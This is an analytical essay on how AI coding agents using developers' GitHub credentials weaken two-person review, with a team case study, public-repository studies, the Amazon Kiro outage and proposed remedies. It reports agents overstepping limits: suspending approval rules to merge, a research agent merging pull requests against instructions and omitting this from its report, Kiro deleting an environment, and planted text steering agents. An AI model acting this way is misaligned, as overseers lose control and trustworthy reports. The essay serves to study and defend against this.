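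The kernel's "Signed-off-by" line is also only text, and an agent with shell access could type it. Its value comes from the promise a person makes by adding it. When the agent opens a pull request on GitHub, Ana makes no such promise, because her name appears automatically whether or not she has read the code.

A team that wants a pull request from Ana's account to show that she takes responsibility for the change can copy the kernel's procedure. The agent stops after committing the fix on her machine, and Ana reads the diff, pushes the branch and opens the pull request herself. This takes her a few minutes per change and makes the agent less independent. Blocking the agent from using "git push" and "gh" helps to maintain this practice, but the team still has to trust Ana to follow it.

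### When Ana's account is the safer author

Using Ana's account gives better protection than using a bot's against Ana approving a change she requested. Suppose her company builds its own hosted agent, which acts through a GitHub App, and no requester rule covers it. Ana can ask for a change and give the one required approval herself. The latest-push rule does not stop her, because the app made the last push. GitHub closed this gap for Copilot.

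If Ana instead runs a local agent with her own credentials, GitHub lists her as the author and does not count her approval, so Ben has to review the change. The usual rule that authors can't approve their own changes therefore applies to the right person, and GitHub doesn't need to detect that an agent was involved.

Giving an agent its own bot account creates a clearer record of what the software did. But unless a rule stops the developer who requested a change from approving it, the change can be merged without a second person reading it. A team that moves its agents from developers' accounts to bot accounts could therefore weaken its review process while believing it had strengthened it.

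The advantage of using Ana's account depends on another person independently approving the pull request. GitHub does not let Ana approve her own pull request, but it cannot distinguish an approval Ben gives himself from one an agent submits with his credentials.

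## When developer credentials defeat the self-review rule

GitHub checks that the account approving a pull request is not the account that opened it. Teams turn this requirement on because they want a second person to judge each change. GitHub's own explanations are unclear about the difference between an account and a person. In its 2022 announcement about approvals by Actions, GitHub warned of merging a change "that was not reviewed by another user", where "user" could mean either.

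Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a security standard for how organisations produce software. SLSA (2025) described a new level, "Two-Party Review", at which two people must approve changes. SLSA's *Source* defines a "trusted person" as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes, and puts automation in a separate category, the "trusted robot".

### From two accounts to two people

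Suppose Ana's account opens a pull request and Ben's account approves it. It follows that a second person judged the change if four other things are true:

- The owner of the author's account directed the change.
- Somebody else owns the approving account.
- That person decided to approve, rather than leaving the decision to someone or something else using the account.
- They read the change before deciding.

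GitHub checks only that the two accounts differ, not any of these. Judging a change here means reading the finished version and deciding whether it should be merged, so asking for a change doesn't count as judging it.

The comparison could give the wrong result even before agents arrived. In *Allow author to approve own PR if someone else has committed*, GitHub user quilicicf described a developer who starts a pull request and then falls ill, leaving a colleague to finish it. The first developer could usefully review the colleague's work, but GitHub will not accept her approval because her account opened the pull request. Under the self-review rule alone, the colleague's approval would count, even though he or she wrote much of the code.

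The table covers six cases involving agents. In all six, the branch requires one approval, and anyone who approves a change in person has read it. Copilot code review cannot supply the approval in these cases, although GitHub has let administrators allow that since September 2026.

| Case | Who directed the change | Author account | Approving account | Does the approval count? | Fewest people who may have judged the change |
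|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Copilot writes and Ben approves | Ana | Copilot | Ben | Yes | One (Ben) |
| 2. A bot without a requester rule writes and Ana approves | Ana | The bot | Ana | Yes | One (Ana) |
| 3. Ana's local agent writes and Ana tries to approve | Ana | Ana | Ana | No | One (Ana), but the change cannot merge yet |
| 4. Ben's agent writes and Ana's agent approves | Ben | Ben | Ana | Yes | None |
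| 5. One session uses both a bot identity and Ana's account | Ana | The bot | Ana | Yes, unless a requester rule covers the bot | None |
| 6. Ana's agent suspends the approval requirement | Ana | Ana | None | No approval is necessary | None |

### When a bot writes the change

When Ana asks Copilot to write a change, GitHub does not count her approval, so the approval has to come from Ben's account. If Ben reviews the change himself, someone other than Ana has judged it.

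However, Ben may be the only person who has read the code. When Ana writes a fix by hand, Ben's review means that two people have considered it, but when Copilot writes the fix, Ana may have read only the issue. Copilot requests her review, but Ben can mark the draft as ready, approve it and merge it without her. To meet SLSA's requirement that two people approve, Ana's request for the fix would have to count as approval of code she has not seen, which seems hard to justify.

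If a bot built by Ana's company writes the change instead, and no requester rule covers it, Ana's approval is enough. Nobody has misused a credential, because the bot and Ana each used their own account. But Ana directed the change, even though the bot's account is listed as its author, and she is the only person who has reviewed it.

Ana writes the prompt, which largely determines what the company's agent builds, so for the purpose of review its work is closer to her own than to a colleague's. This holds even if the agent counts as a second party to the change and meets SLSA's requirement for a trusted robot, that nobody can unilaterally influence its identity or codebase. The agent might meet that requirement, since Ana may be unable to alter the program on her own.

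### When an agent uses Ana's account

When Ana's local agent opens a pull request as Ana, an approval from her account cannot count, whether she or the agent submits it. If Ben approves the change himself, a second person has judged it, so the self-review rule gives the right result.

Even if an attacker's text leads the agent to propose a change that Ana never asked for, the agent still cannot supply the missing approval from her account. But if the team lets Copilot's approvals count, Copilot can supply it instead of Ben.

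The result changes when Ben also runs a local agent. He tells it to fix a bug, and it opens a pull request as Ben. Ana has told her agent to deal with review requests, and it approves the pull request as Ana. GitHub counts the approval because it comes from a different account than the pull request.

Stricter settings don't help. The approval applies to the latest diff, so it is not dismissed as stale. Ben's account made the last push, so an approval from Ana's account satisfies the latest-push rule. Requiring two approvals would involve a third account, but another agent might be using it. A code owner requirement determines which account must approve, but not who is using it.

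Perhaps nobody has read this change, because Ben relied on Ana to catch mistakes and Ana assumed Ben had checked the code before proposing it. Or Ana may have read every line and asked her agent only to submit the approval. Manji, whose agents submitted approvals through Manji's own account, reports delegating in both ways without recording which approvals were which. GitHub stores the same information either way. When a team bars whoever started a deployment from approving it, GitHub also compares accounts.

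A single agent session can also act as both author and reviewer. Suppose Ana's company gives its agents a bot identity but leaves her token on her machine, where the agent can use it. The agent can then open a pull request as the bot and approve it as Ana. If no requester rule covers the bot, the approval counts.

Letting a session approve its own work is probably worse than having two agents. Ana's agent has different instructions from Ben's and first sees the code when it reviews it. A session that reviews its own code may repeat the misunderstanding that caused a mistake. If an attacker's text misled the session while it was writing the code, the same text may also influence the approval.

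GitHub's requester rule prevents this when the bot is Copilot. If Ana's local agent uses her account to give Copilot a task, GitHub treats Ana as the requester and does not count an approval from her account. The rule works even if GitHub can't detect that an agent made the request, because the request and the approval come from the same account.

So a bot identity gives an agent another account, but the agent can still use Ana's. Manji also concludes that separate identities are not enough by themselves.

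### When an agent can change the rule

If Ana administers the repository, her credentials may let an agent change the rule instead of satisfying it. According to GitHub, people with admin access can create, edit and delete rulesets. The agent could suspend the approval requirement and merge a change that nobody had approved. If it then restored the requirement, the settings would look the same as before. Manji notes that GitHub's branch protection settings show only the current rules.

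The agent would not need a malicious aim. Ana might ask it to release an urgent fix, and it might treat the missing approval as an obstacle to remove, like a failing test.

Whether this is possible depends on the credential. Neither an SSH key nor a fine-grained token limited to code and pull requests lets its holder edit a ruleset. But if the team has kept GitHub's default exemption for administrators, the agent may be able to merge without an approval and without editing the ruleset.

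SLSA defines an administrator as a human who can perform privileged operations, such as changing security policies. When an agent uses Ana's token to change a policy, the change appears under a human administrator's name, so someone checking the names would think an administrator who fits this definition had made it.

The self-review rule therefore still works when Ana's agent opens a pull request as Ana. But because the agent can act through her account, an approval from that account no longer shows that Ana decided to approve. If the account has admin access, a merge no longer shows that anyone had to approve the change. When an agent uses a bot identity, the person who requested the work can approve it unless another rule prevents that, even if people keep their credentials private.

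### When Ben asks Copilot to change Ana's pull request

A reviewer can also direct part of the change he is reviewing. For example, Ben might ask Copilot to rewrite the validation in Ana's pull request and then approve the entire pull request. According to GitHub's spring 2026 instructions, Copilot requests a review from the person who asked for the changes.

GitHub does not document whether Ben's approval then counts. It does count under a literal reading of GitHub's requester rule, because the pull request is Ana's.

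GitHub's *Revisión de una solicitud de incorporación de cambios creada por Copilot*, which survives in an unofficial copy from July 2025, covered a related case in which further changes were made to a pull request that Copilot had opened. With the latest-push rule on, the final push needed one more approval than the branch normally required, and the person who had started the task could not supply any of these approvals. But if someone else had requested Copilot's latest change, "their approval can count".

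Suppose Ana had started the task, Ben had asked for the latest revision, and the branch normally required one approval. The final push would have needed two approvals, and Ana could not have given either. Ben could have given one, even though he had requested the revision, but a third colleague would have had to give the other. By spring 2026, GitHub had removed both the extra approval and the sentence about later requesters from this page.

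GitHub may also have removed a safeguard in March 2026, when it began pushing Copilot's changes straight to the existing branch. Before then, according to GitHub (2025), the original pull request stayed unchanged until somebody merged Copilot's work into it. If Ben did that merge, GitHub presumably treated him as the last pusher, so the latest-push rule would have discounted his approval. Now the last push comes from Copilot's account, so his approval may count, though GitHub does not confirm this.

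If Ben's approval counts, he is a second reader for the code Ana wrote. But he asked for the rewrite himself, and GitHub does not require anyone else, including Ana, to read it before she merges.

### What this means for hosted agents

Several of the limits on Copilot depend on a person doing something. GitHub says that Copilot's draft pull requests "must be reviewed and merged by a human". When GitHub introduced the option to skip workflow approval, it also described workflows as waiting for a human, but its documentation refers to "a user with write access". The documentation is more accurate, because GitHub can check an account's permissions but cannot tell whether a person clicked the button.

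Suppose Copilot writes a change at Ana's request, and Ben's local agent can use his signed-in session. The local agent could mark the draft as ready, start the workflows, approve the change and merge it, all as Ben. Copilot would have stayed within its limits, since it approved and merged nothing. Even if no person had judged the change, GitHub would show Copilot as the author, Ana as the requester and Ben as the approver, just as it does when Ben reviews the change himself.

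The same could happen with Ana's nightly automation. If Ben's agent approved and merged the automation's pull request as Ben, the code could reach main while Ana and Ben were both asleep.

The limits on Copilot's own access, such as its confinement to one branch, would still work. They restrict the damage Copilot can do, but they do not provide human review. Human review depends on restrictions on human accounts, which work as intended only while people alone use those accounts. A team therefore cannot get human review by moving Ana's work to Copilot if Ben still lets a local agent approve changes in his name.

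### Sharing passwords and approving unread

People could always share passwords or approve changes without reading them, and Manji agrees that agents did not create new kinds of control failure. Teams already submitted approvals under shared credentials and had written rules that they did not enforce. According to Manji, agents made these weaknesses matter more often, and the actor in each case was now a session using a person's account.

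The objection is right that an approval never proved that somebody had read the change. It was evidence, and its strength depended on how people usually behaved. Let *p* be the share of approvals that account owners submit themselves, and let *q* be the share of those for which the owner has read the change. Let *r* be the share of agent-submitted approvals for which the owner has read it. The share of all approvals backed by the owner's reading is then:

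*pq* + (1 − *p*)*r*

If everyone submits their own approvals, *p* is 1 and the result is *q*. Suppose, with invented figures, that people read 80 percent of the changes they approve themselves. If agents begin to submit half the approvals, and the owners read only 20 percent of those changes, the share of all approved changes that people read falls from 80 to 50 percent. A team can roughly estimate *q* by asking its reviewers how they work. But GitHub's approval records do not show *p* or *r*, so they could look the same before and after the fall.

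An unread approval by Ben also differs from one that his agent decides to give. If Ben clicks "Approve" without looking, he has made a decision, he knows he skipped the review, and Ana can ask him why. If his agent approves while he is in a meeting, he may not know the pull request exists. He may have agreed to let the agent handle reviews in general, but he hasn't decided anything about this change.

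Sharing a password is usually a deliberate act, and most developers know they should avoid it. A local agent can usually use Ana's credentials without any such step, so she may unthinkingly give it the power to approve changes. The agent can then keep approving changes for as long as it runs, while even a careless human reviewer needs a moment for each one.

The account comparison still offers some protection against theft. A 2024 draft of the SLSA standard described the benefit of its then-strictest level as forcing an attacker to compromise two members' accounts. Somebody who steals only Ben's token needs an approval from another account. If Ana reviews changes herself, the thief has to get the change past her.

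If Ana's agent decides on its own whether to approve a change, the thief only has to write one that the agent will accept. An outsider might not even need to steal a token. Both agents may read the same issues and files, so text planted there could mislead Ben's agent into writing a harmful change and Ana's agent into approving it. GitHub would count the approval, and neither Ana nor Ben would have lost control of a password.

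## Evidence from teams and public repositories

GitHub's records look the same whether a person or an agent submits an approval, so counting agents' approvals requires a second source. Claude Code saves a transcript of each session on the developer's machine, including the commands the agent ran. Manji matched these transcripts to GitHub's records for twelve weeks of work at Bashi AI, and knew of no earlier study that had tested such records inside a team that relies on them.

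### Three people and their accounts

Bashi AI's software reads borrowers' financial documents and drafts credit memos for funds that lend money. The company was preparing for SOC 2, an outside audit of how a firm protects its clients' data, and planned to show the auditor that each change had been approved by someone other than the person who wrote it. Its engineering team had a technical lead, who also wrote the study, and two software engineers.

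The lead directed many Claude Code sessions at once. One of them, the orchestrator, kept track of the work and ran the merges. Another read the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals, and most of the rest wrote code. These sessions all acted through the lead's GitHub account, which could open, approve and merge pull requests and change branch protection. The engineers' agents used the engineers' accounts, and no agent had a bot identity.

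Changes to the main and production branches needed one passing check and one approval from an account other than the author's. New commits dismissed earlier approvals. Until 27 September 2026, administrators could merge without the approval, and most merges happened that way. The team then followed the approval rule for five days with some deliberate exceptions, and from 3 October the rule was always enforced for everyone.

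### How the study tests a merge

The team merged 786 pull requests between 21 July and 16 October. Manji set aside 63 from a bot that updates dependencies and tested each of the others against two conditions:

- Before the merge, an account other than the author's had approved the pull request's last commit. That approval was the reviewer's latest review, and nothing had dismissed it.
- The compulsory check had run on the same commit. The latest run to start before the merge had also finished before it, and had succeeded.

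Suppose Ben approves Ana's pull request, and she then pushes another commit and merges. The merge fails the first condition because he approved an older commit. If she merges while the tests are still running, the merge fails the second condition, even if they pass a minute later.

GitHub should already guarantee both conditions wherever branch protection is on. The test is still useful because it checks stored records, so it can find merges made while the rules were off or into a branch they did not cover.

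To find out how each approval reached GitHub, Manji searched the transcripts for commands that approve or merge pull requests. A command counted as a match if it came at most ten minutes before the event on GitHub, or four hours if a script was waiting for tests. A manual check of 15 approvals and 15 merges found one error, a merge made by a later agent command. A match shows that an agent issued a command, but not whether a person had decided on it. Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, so the matching starts on 14 September.

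### All 263 merges passed

Before 28 September, only 103 of 391 merges met both conditions. The check had passed before 379 of the 391, so most of the merges that fell short did so because approvals were missing or outdated. In the next five days, 41 of 59 merges met both conditions. From 3 October, 267 of 273 did, including all 263 merges into main. The other six were merges into working branches, which the team's rule did not cover.

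An auditor who looked only at main after 3 October would find a perfect record. The table shows whose approvals it consisted of.

| Whose approval counted | Whose account opened the pull request | Merges into main |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's | The lead's | 185 |
| An engineer's | The other engineer's | 7 |
| Only the lead's | An engineer's, with signs of an agent's work | 57 |
| Only the lead's | An engineer's, without such signs | 14 |

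An agent session had submitted every approval in the last two rows. So 71 of the 263 merges, or 27 percent, had only approvals that an agent had submitted through the lead's account. By 16 October, 43 of these had reached production. In the 57 merges with signs of an agent's work, agents had worked on both the change and its approval, as when Ben's agent writes a change and Ana's agent approves it.

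The lead's account shows the same pattern over a slightly longer period. From 28 September, it approved 86 pull requests across all branches, excluding the dependency bot's, and sessions submitted every approval. It also made 317 of the 332 merges in that period. Sessions ran the merge command or a merge script for 262 of these and set GitHub to merge another 24 automatically.

The previous section used *p* for the share of approvals that account owners submit themselves. For the lead's account, *p* was zero, at least on those 86 pull requests, so the share of them that the lead had read is *r*, which nobody recorded.

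### What is known about the decisions

Manji warns against describing the 71 merges as changes that no person approved. The lead made some of the decisions and left others to sessions instructed to review the code critically, but did not record which, so it is unknown who decided on each merge. The transcripts show that a session reviewed pull requests before approving them, so a model had usually examined the code even if the lead had not.

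Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines and so could not tell whether people or agents had submitted the approvals on the other 192 merges. In a short survey, one engineer described using review agents that read the diff, run the tests and draft the review. The engineer then checks the findings and decides what to post. The 27 percent is therefore a minimum for merges that rested only on agent-submitted approvals, and the study sets no useful maximum.

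The same engineer rated the statement "I've read and understood every changed line" 3 out of 5, and the other rated it 4. These answers suggest that even when a person decides to approve a change, they may not have read it fully. The first engineer's approval means roughly that a person checked what the agents had found and accepted the change. This kind of review could easily miss a problem that the agents missed.

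Both engineers said their reviews were most useful when they tested a change against something outside the diff. One found a test that had passed GitHub's check but failed three out of five times on their own machine. The other mentioned trying boundary values, the extreme inputs at which programs often fail. They found it less useful to read only the diff or repeat what the automated tests had already shown.

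GitHub's records can also omit part of a decision that a person actually made. On 16 October, the first engineer approved two pull requests on condition that somebody fix a figure that could wrongly pass as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and the lead's account merged both changes without the fix. A condition written in the text of an approval has no effect on the merge, but the engineer could have prevented this by requesting changes.

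Strict settings created some approvals that meant little. From 28 September, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals because the latest commit had changed. In 29 of those cases, a person or an agent had only updated the branch from main. The first engineer said that approving again after such an update, with an unchanged diff, took "close to zero effort". That seems reasonable, but an auditor who counts approvals would give these approvals the same weight as careful reviews.

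### Written instructions and the approval rule

The lead's account had administrator permission, and sessions used the account to suspend the approval rule as well as to satisfy it. In late September and on 1 October, they switched enforcement off to let particular merges through, then restored it. The team had recorded most of these as emergency exceptions during security work, so the agents were not acting against everyone's wishes. In the five-day transition, 17 merges into main and production went through without meeting both conditions. Thirteen were approved afterwards and four never were. Every change to branch protection that Manji found in the transcripts came from a session, though changes made through GitHub's website would not appear there.

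In August, an agent acted against its instructions. The lead had started it to do research and told it to report back and take no action, but it merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. Its report did not mention these actions, and the team found out about them from a routine check of the repository.

After mistakes like this one, the team wrote standing corrections into files that later sessions would read, including 45 between 21 September and 8 October. Only three of the 45 were backed by a technical mechanism, such as a script that blocks the action, and seven were partly backed by one. The other 35 were only instructions. They are weaker than the limits on a hosted agent's account because an agent could ignore them, or never see them if nobody gave it the file.

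In another incident, sessions had split a redesign into a chain of eight pull requests, each building on the one before, and an engineer had approved all eight. On 14 October the orchestrator, an agent with merge permission, merged the upper seven into one another in 58 seconds. Each merge changed the next pull request's last commit, so six of the seven merges relied on outdated approvals, and tests on the new commits started only 8 to 11 minutes later.

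No rule prevented this, because the merges went into working branches. The tests later passed. When the combined change was ready to enter main, GitHub had dismissed the old approval, so the engineer had to approve the change again. Branch protection therefore worked where the team had applied it. But the history attributes seven merges to the technical lead, although an agent planned and made them.

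### How much weight the study can bear

The study covers one firm, one repository and three people, with only two weeks of full enforcement. Manji ran the agents, had administrator permission, chose which incidents to record and managed both engineers who answered the survey. Claude helped analyse the data and write the paper. A model also helped sort the 45 corrections, and no second person checked the sorting. No auditor has assessed the evidence. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis because the code and transcripts are private, although Manji plans to release the scripts and summary tables.

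Part of the history also comes from a change log that agents helped to write. On 1 October a script read the wrong status and merged four pull requests as if their tests had passed, and the log recorded them as passing. Manji used the log only for dates and causes, and checked the result of each merge against GitHub's records.

These weaknesses affect the explanation of why things happened more than the main counts. The figures of 71 and 86 come from GitHub's records and logged commands, which leave little room for interpretation. A company about to face an audit also seems to have little reason to exaggerate how many of its approvals came from agents. But the study doesn't show how common it is for merges to depend on an agent's approval. In another team, the lead might approve every change by hand.

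### Agents in public pull requests

Public repositories offer a much larger sample, though without transcripts. In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) analysed 29,585 pull requests associated with five coding tools to find out who started the work on each one and who merged it. More than 90 percent of the pull requests date from April to September 2025, so the results describe an early stage of these products.

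The tools differ sharply in who starts the pull requests. Agents started at least 96 percent of those associated with Cursor, Devin (Cognition's coding agent) and Copilot, while people started at least 95.6 percent of those associated with OpenAI's tools and Claude Code. Chung and Hassan call the first three "collaborators", which start work that people review, and the other two "assistants", which help with work that a person directs.

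OpenAI's tools account for 20,857 of the pull requests and Claude Code for only 338, so the paper presents its findings about Claude as tentative.

This may not show how independently the agents work, because the study assumes that the account behind the first commit started the work. The work counts as started by an agent if GitHub labels that account a bot or if its login name contains a word such as "bot", "copilot" or "claude". Otherwise it counts as started by a person. A developer with the login "talbot" would count as an agent, but the study found that such errors affected only 0.36 percent of the events it could check.

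A more serious problem arises when an agent commits under a developer's name. Suppose Ana asks Copilot to fix a bug, and the next day gives Claude Code a similar task in the same words. Copilot names itself as the author of its commit, while Claude Code by default leaves Ana as the author and adds itself as co-author. The study would classify the first fix as started by an agent and the second as started by a person, even though Ana initiated both in the same way.

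### Whose login each tool uses

Robbes and colleagues (2026) observed that agents may open pull requests under the account of the user who started them or under their own. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, call it "unreliable" to identify agents by login alone. Some agents use a bot account, while others use a person's login and leave a recognisable line or link in the text. That text can also mislead, because one agent sometimes quotes another's.

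The table sets the classification beside the signs that these tools leave.

| Tool | Pull requests | Who usually started the work, according to Chung and Hassan | Sign of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tools | 20,857 | A person | "codex" in the branch name or label, or a link to Codex |
| Devin | 4,229 | An agent | Its own bot account |
| Copilot | 2,862 | An agent | Its own account as commit author |
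| Cursor | 1,299 | An agent | Its own address on commits, or a link in the text |
| Claude Code | 338 | A person | A co-author line |

Whether an agent has its own account closely matches who starts its work. According to the study, Copilot and Devin, which have their own accounts, start their own work, while people start the work of Codex and Claude Code, which mostly leave signs other than an account. Codex's email address appears on very few of the commits that Robbes and colleagues searched, which suggests that its work usually carried a developer's name.

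Cursor is harder to classify. Its address appears on tens of thousands of commits, so a search for "cursor" in the login would often find it. But Selvanayagam and Ghaleb list a link in the pull request's text as the sign of Cursor's work, and Cursor's automations can open pull requests under a user's name. The result may therefore depend on whether a researcher checks the account that made the first commit or the one that opened the pull request.

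Chung and Hassan checked whether the contrast came from differences between projects. In 34 repositories that used both groups of tools, agents appeared to start 97.1 percent of the "collaborators'" pull requests and 0.3 percent of the "assistants'". They take this as a sign that the tools' design explains the contrast.

That is probably right in a narrow sense, because the choice of account is part of a tool's design. But the check cannot distinguish an agent's initiative from the credentials it uses. Copilot commits under its own name in every repository, and Claude Code normally commits under the developer's, so the gap would remain even if people directed all five tools in the same way. Figures this close to 0 and 100 percent also look more like the effect of a default setting than of people's habits, which would probably vary between projects and tasks.

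The label "agent-initiated" is also misleading for Copilot. Copilot cloud agent starts an ordinary task only when somebody with write access asks it to, so a person has chosen the task even though the agent makes the first commit. In most other cases, researchers cannot see who chose the task. Robbes and colleagues point out that the first prompt is usually not in the repository unless someone assigned the agent an issue.

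The contrast does not separate hosted machines from local ones either. Robbes and colleagues report that Codex pull requests can link to a detailed record of the run on OpenAI's servers. Some of the work the study attributes to people therefore probably ran on a provider's machines, even though the commits carried a developer's name. Developers can now also assign issues to Codex on GitHub, where it acts through its own app. If researchers repeated the study today, they might count those tasks as started by agents, although developers would be directing them much as before.

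The contrast is good evidence that some tools put their own name on their work and others use the developer's, but weak evidence that the first group acts more independently. A better test of independence would compare the prompts, or follow one tool that can commit under either kind of account.

### Merges under human accounts

Chung and Hassan also report that people kept almost all the authority to merge. Only 54 merges, or 0.24 percent, came from accounts that the study classed as agents. In 33 of these, a person had completed a review before a bot carried out the merge. The other 21 had no recorded review. Chung and Hassan treat these 21 as an upper limit on merges that agents decided by themselves, and note that a person may have set up many of them in advance. GitHub's logs show which account carried out a merge but not who decided to merge.

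The figure of 21 is an upper limit only on the merges that agents made under bot accounts. In the Bashi AI study, sessions issued nearly all the merges from the lead's account, and Chung and Hassan's method would count each one as a merge by a person. Any merges that agents made with a developer's credentials would likewise be among the thousands of apparently human ones, and the data gives no way to count them.

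The study found that 90.3 percent of Copilot's pull requests entered review, while 76.5 percent of those from OpenAI's tools went straight to a merge. This doesn't necessarily mean that people check a hosted agent's work more carefully, because the study counts a pull request as entering review as soon as somebody requests a review, and Copilot requests one itself when it finishes. Robbes and colleagues add that Codex's users tend to revise its work privately before they open a pull request, whereas Copilot's revisions take place in public. Someone may therefore have read some of the code from OpenAI's tools before it reached GitHub.

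Even when a review took place, the study could not distinguish a 30-second approval from a thorough reading. It also left out 42 percent of Copilot's pull requests, mostly because its data covered only the first 30 events of each pull request, which left out how the longer ones ended. These longer pull requests probably had more discussion than the rest.

### What researchers miss when they search for agents

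Selvanayagam and Ghaleb avoided some of these problems by requiring stronger evidence. They began with about 4.6 million pull requests that agents might have written, and kept only those with a recognisable signature in the text or an account that clearly belonged to an AI company. This removed 38 percent, nearly all because the only sign of an agent was a branch name, which a developer can choose freely. The remaining sample is more reliable, but it leaves out many pull requests whose code an agent may well have written.

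Studies that look for agents in commits can also miss some of their use. Robbes and colleagues found that more than 40 percent of projects with some sign of coding agents had no such sign in their commits. Some of those projects may have set up an agent and never used it. In others, developers may commit the agent's work themselves or turn off its signature.

The signs of AI use look more complete for reviews, because most major review tools post under their makers' bot accounts, which researchers can easily find. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found at least one AI review on 8.8 percent of the 2.8 million agent-written pull requests in their sample. They describe their counts as minimums, and a review in the sample is not necessarily an approval.

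The approvals that matter most here, those an agent gives under a person's name, would be the hardest for researchers to find. A session that approves a pull request as Ana uses a human login and doesn't have to leave any text. Researchers who searched Bashi AI's repository for bot reviewers would find none behind the 71 merges, unless a session had signed its review. Public data can therefore show that AI products review a growing amount of code under their own names, but it provides almost no information about how often agents approve code under someone else's.

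### Amazon's Kiro agent

Agents can also use a person's permissions outside the pull request. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported on an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. According to The Standard's summary of the report, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system that customers used. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the outage lasted 13 hours.

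The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them that person's permissions. According to The Decoder's account of the report, such changes normally require a second person's approval, but the engineers did not need it.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically a role with the wrong permissions, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the event affected one service, which helps customers track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. It called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". According to The Decoder, Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts.

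The two sides disagree about whether to blame the AI, but less about the permissions. Amazon blames the engineer's excessive permissions, which explain Kiro's action only if Kiro could use them, so its defence is consistent with the report on that point. In its reply, Amazon does not directly say whether anyone else had to approve the change. But the safeguards it added afterwards included mandatory peer review for production access, which suggests that the access in this case had not required it.

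This rule seems to concern production access rather than AI tools as such. In March, after reports about separate incidents on its retail site, Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools, according to Fortune (2026).

Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment. Narrower permissions or a second approver could have prevented that too, so Amazon's argument supports limiting the engineer's account whether or not an agent uses it. However, The Stack pointed out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a "peer". If an agent can give the approval through a colleague's account, the new safeguard has the same weakness as the approvals at Bashi AI.

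## Whether local agents can be given the same limits

GitHub can limit Copilot because it issues the credential Copilot uses. A team can impose similar limits on an agent on Ana's machine if it controls which credentials the agent can reach. GitHub's rules already handle two of the six cases: Ben reviewing Copilot's work himself, and Ana trying to approve a pull request that her agent opened as her. The other four need a remedy:

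- Ana approves a change she requested from a bot.
- Ben's agent writes a change and Ana's agent approves it.
- One session writes a change as a bot and approves it as Ana.
- An agent suspends the approval requirement.

### A separate account for the local agent

The first step is to give the agent a bot identity. The company can register a GitHub App, install it on the repository and give the agent a one-hour installation token instead of Ana's token. It could also use a machine account, which is an ordinary GitHub account created for software. Either way, GitHub records the agent's pushes, pull requests and reviews under the agent's own name.

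This would tell Ben whether a colleague or an agent prepared a pull request, which he may not know now. Manji asked the two engineers at Bashi AI whether they could tell the difference. One answered 2 out of 5, and relied on comments and a "(via Claude)" tag. Manji also cites another project that moved its agent to a separate GitHub App in October 2026 after finding the same problem. Bashi AI plans to do the same before its audit, but three days after the study period ended, its agents were still using the lead's account.

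A bot identity prevents none of the four cases while Ana's token is still on the machine. Removing the token is not enough either, because an app that can open pull requests can also review them. The app can approve a pull request that Ben's agent opened as Ben, though not one it opened itself.

The new account also lets Ana approve work she asked for, because GitHub's requester rule does not cover the company's own app.

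An agent uses one credential for the repository and another to reach its language model, and a team may have to replace both. On 27 October 2026, GitHub (2026) announced a preview for software built with the Copilot SDK, its kit for adding Copilot to other programs. Such software can now send requests to Copilot for an organisation without a signed-in user's credentials. The organisation gives the app a read-only permission called "Copilot Requests", and GitHub bills the organisation for what the app uses. This permission doesn't let the app open or approve pull requests, so it removes only one reason for leaving a developer's credentials with an agent. In GitHub Actions, Copilot CLI can also use the workflow's built-in token instead of a stored personal one, according to the newsletter Main Branch.

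IlSoftware.it's *GitHub Copilot apre agli agenti autonomi* notes that developers must explicitly configure the software to use the app's credentials, so that it does not fall back on those of a signed-in user. Similarly, if the app's token expired during a long session and Ana's token was still stored on the machine, Git might use hers to push to the repository, and GitHub would record the push as Ana's.

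A newer feature could reveal some mistakes of this kind. GitHub's *Push attribution for commits in limited public preview* (2026) announced that GitHub now records the authenticated pusher of each commit beside the author and committer names, which anyone can type. An optional rule rejects a push if the committer's email address does not belong to the pusher, so it should block an agent that pushes as the app but leaves Ana's address in the committer field. It would accept a push from an agent that used Ana's token and Ana's address, because the two match.

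### Code owners who are all people

GitHub cannot stop the app from submitting reviews, so Manji suggests changing which reviews count. The team would list only people in its code-owners file and require a code owner's approval. For a small repository, the file could be a single line naming Ana and Ben. The app could still comment and approve, but its approval would not satisfy the rule. Manji had not tested this.

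The remedy takes little work, but the CODEOWNERS file needs some care. GitHub applies the last line that matches a file, so if a later line makes a machine account the owner of the documentation folder, that account can approve changes there. Each person should also be listed under only one account.

A team can similarly limit who may dismiss a review that blocks a merge. Until recently, anyone with write access could do this, so an agent with that access could have dismissed Ben's objection. Main Branch reports that a ruleset can now name the users, teams or apps allowed to dismiss such reviews.

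The list of code owners stops an agent from approving through its own account. However, if an agent can still use Ana's token, GitHub counts its approval as a code owner's. Ana can also approve the app's pull requests herself, since she is on the list. So this remedy works only if another one keeps her credentials away from the agent, and it doesn't stop requesters from approving the pull requests they asked for.

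### What a narrower token can do

GitHub's fine-grained tokens cannot separate opening pull requests from approving them, so the closest option is a token that can push code but has no write permission for pull requests. The agent can then push a branch, and Ana opens the pull request herself.

GitHub already separates proposing from approving on npm, the JavaScript package registry it owns. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) describes a token that can submit a new version of a package but not publish it. A maintainer has to approve the release with two-factor authentication. A similar token for pull requests would let an agent propose changes under Ana's name without letting it approve Ben's.

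A narrow permission can also easily leave a risk open. The npm token, for example, can still move the labels that determine which version npm installs by default. An agent using it could not publish a bad version, but it could presumably make an old version with a known security hole the default.

Removing administrator permission prevents an agent from suspending the approval requirement. At Bashi AI, a script once set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. It could not have done this with a credential that lacked access to the settings.

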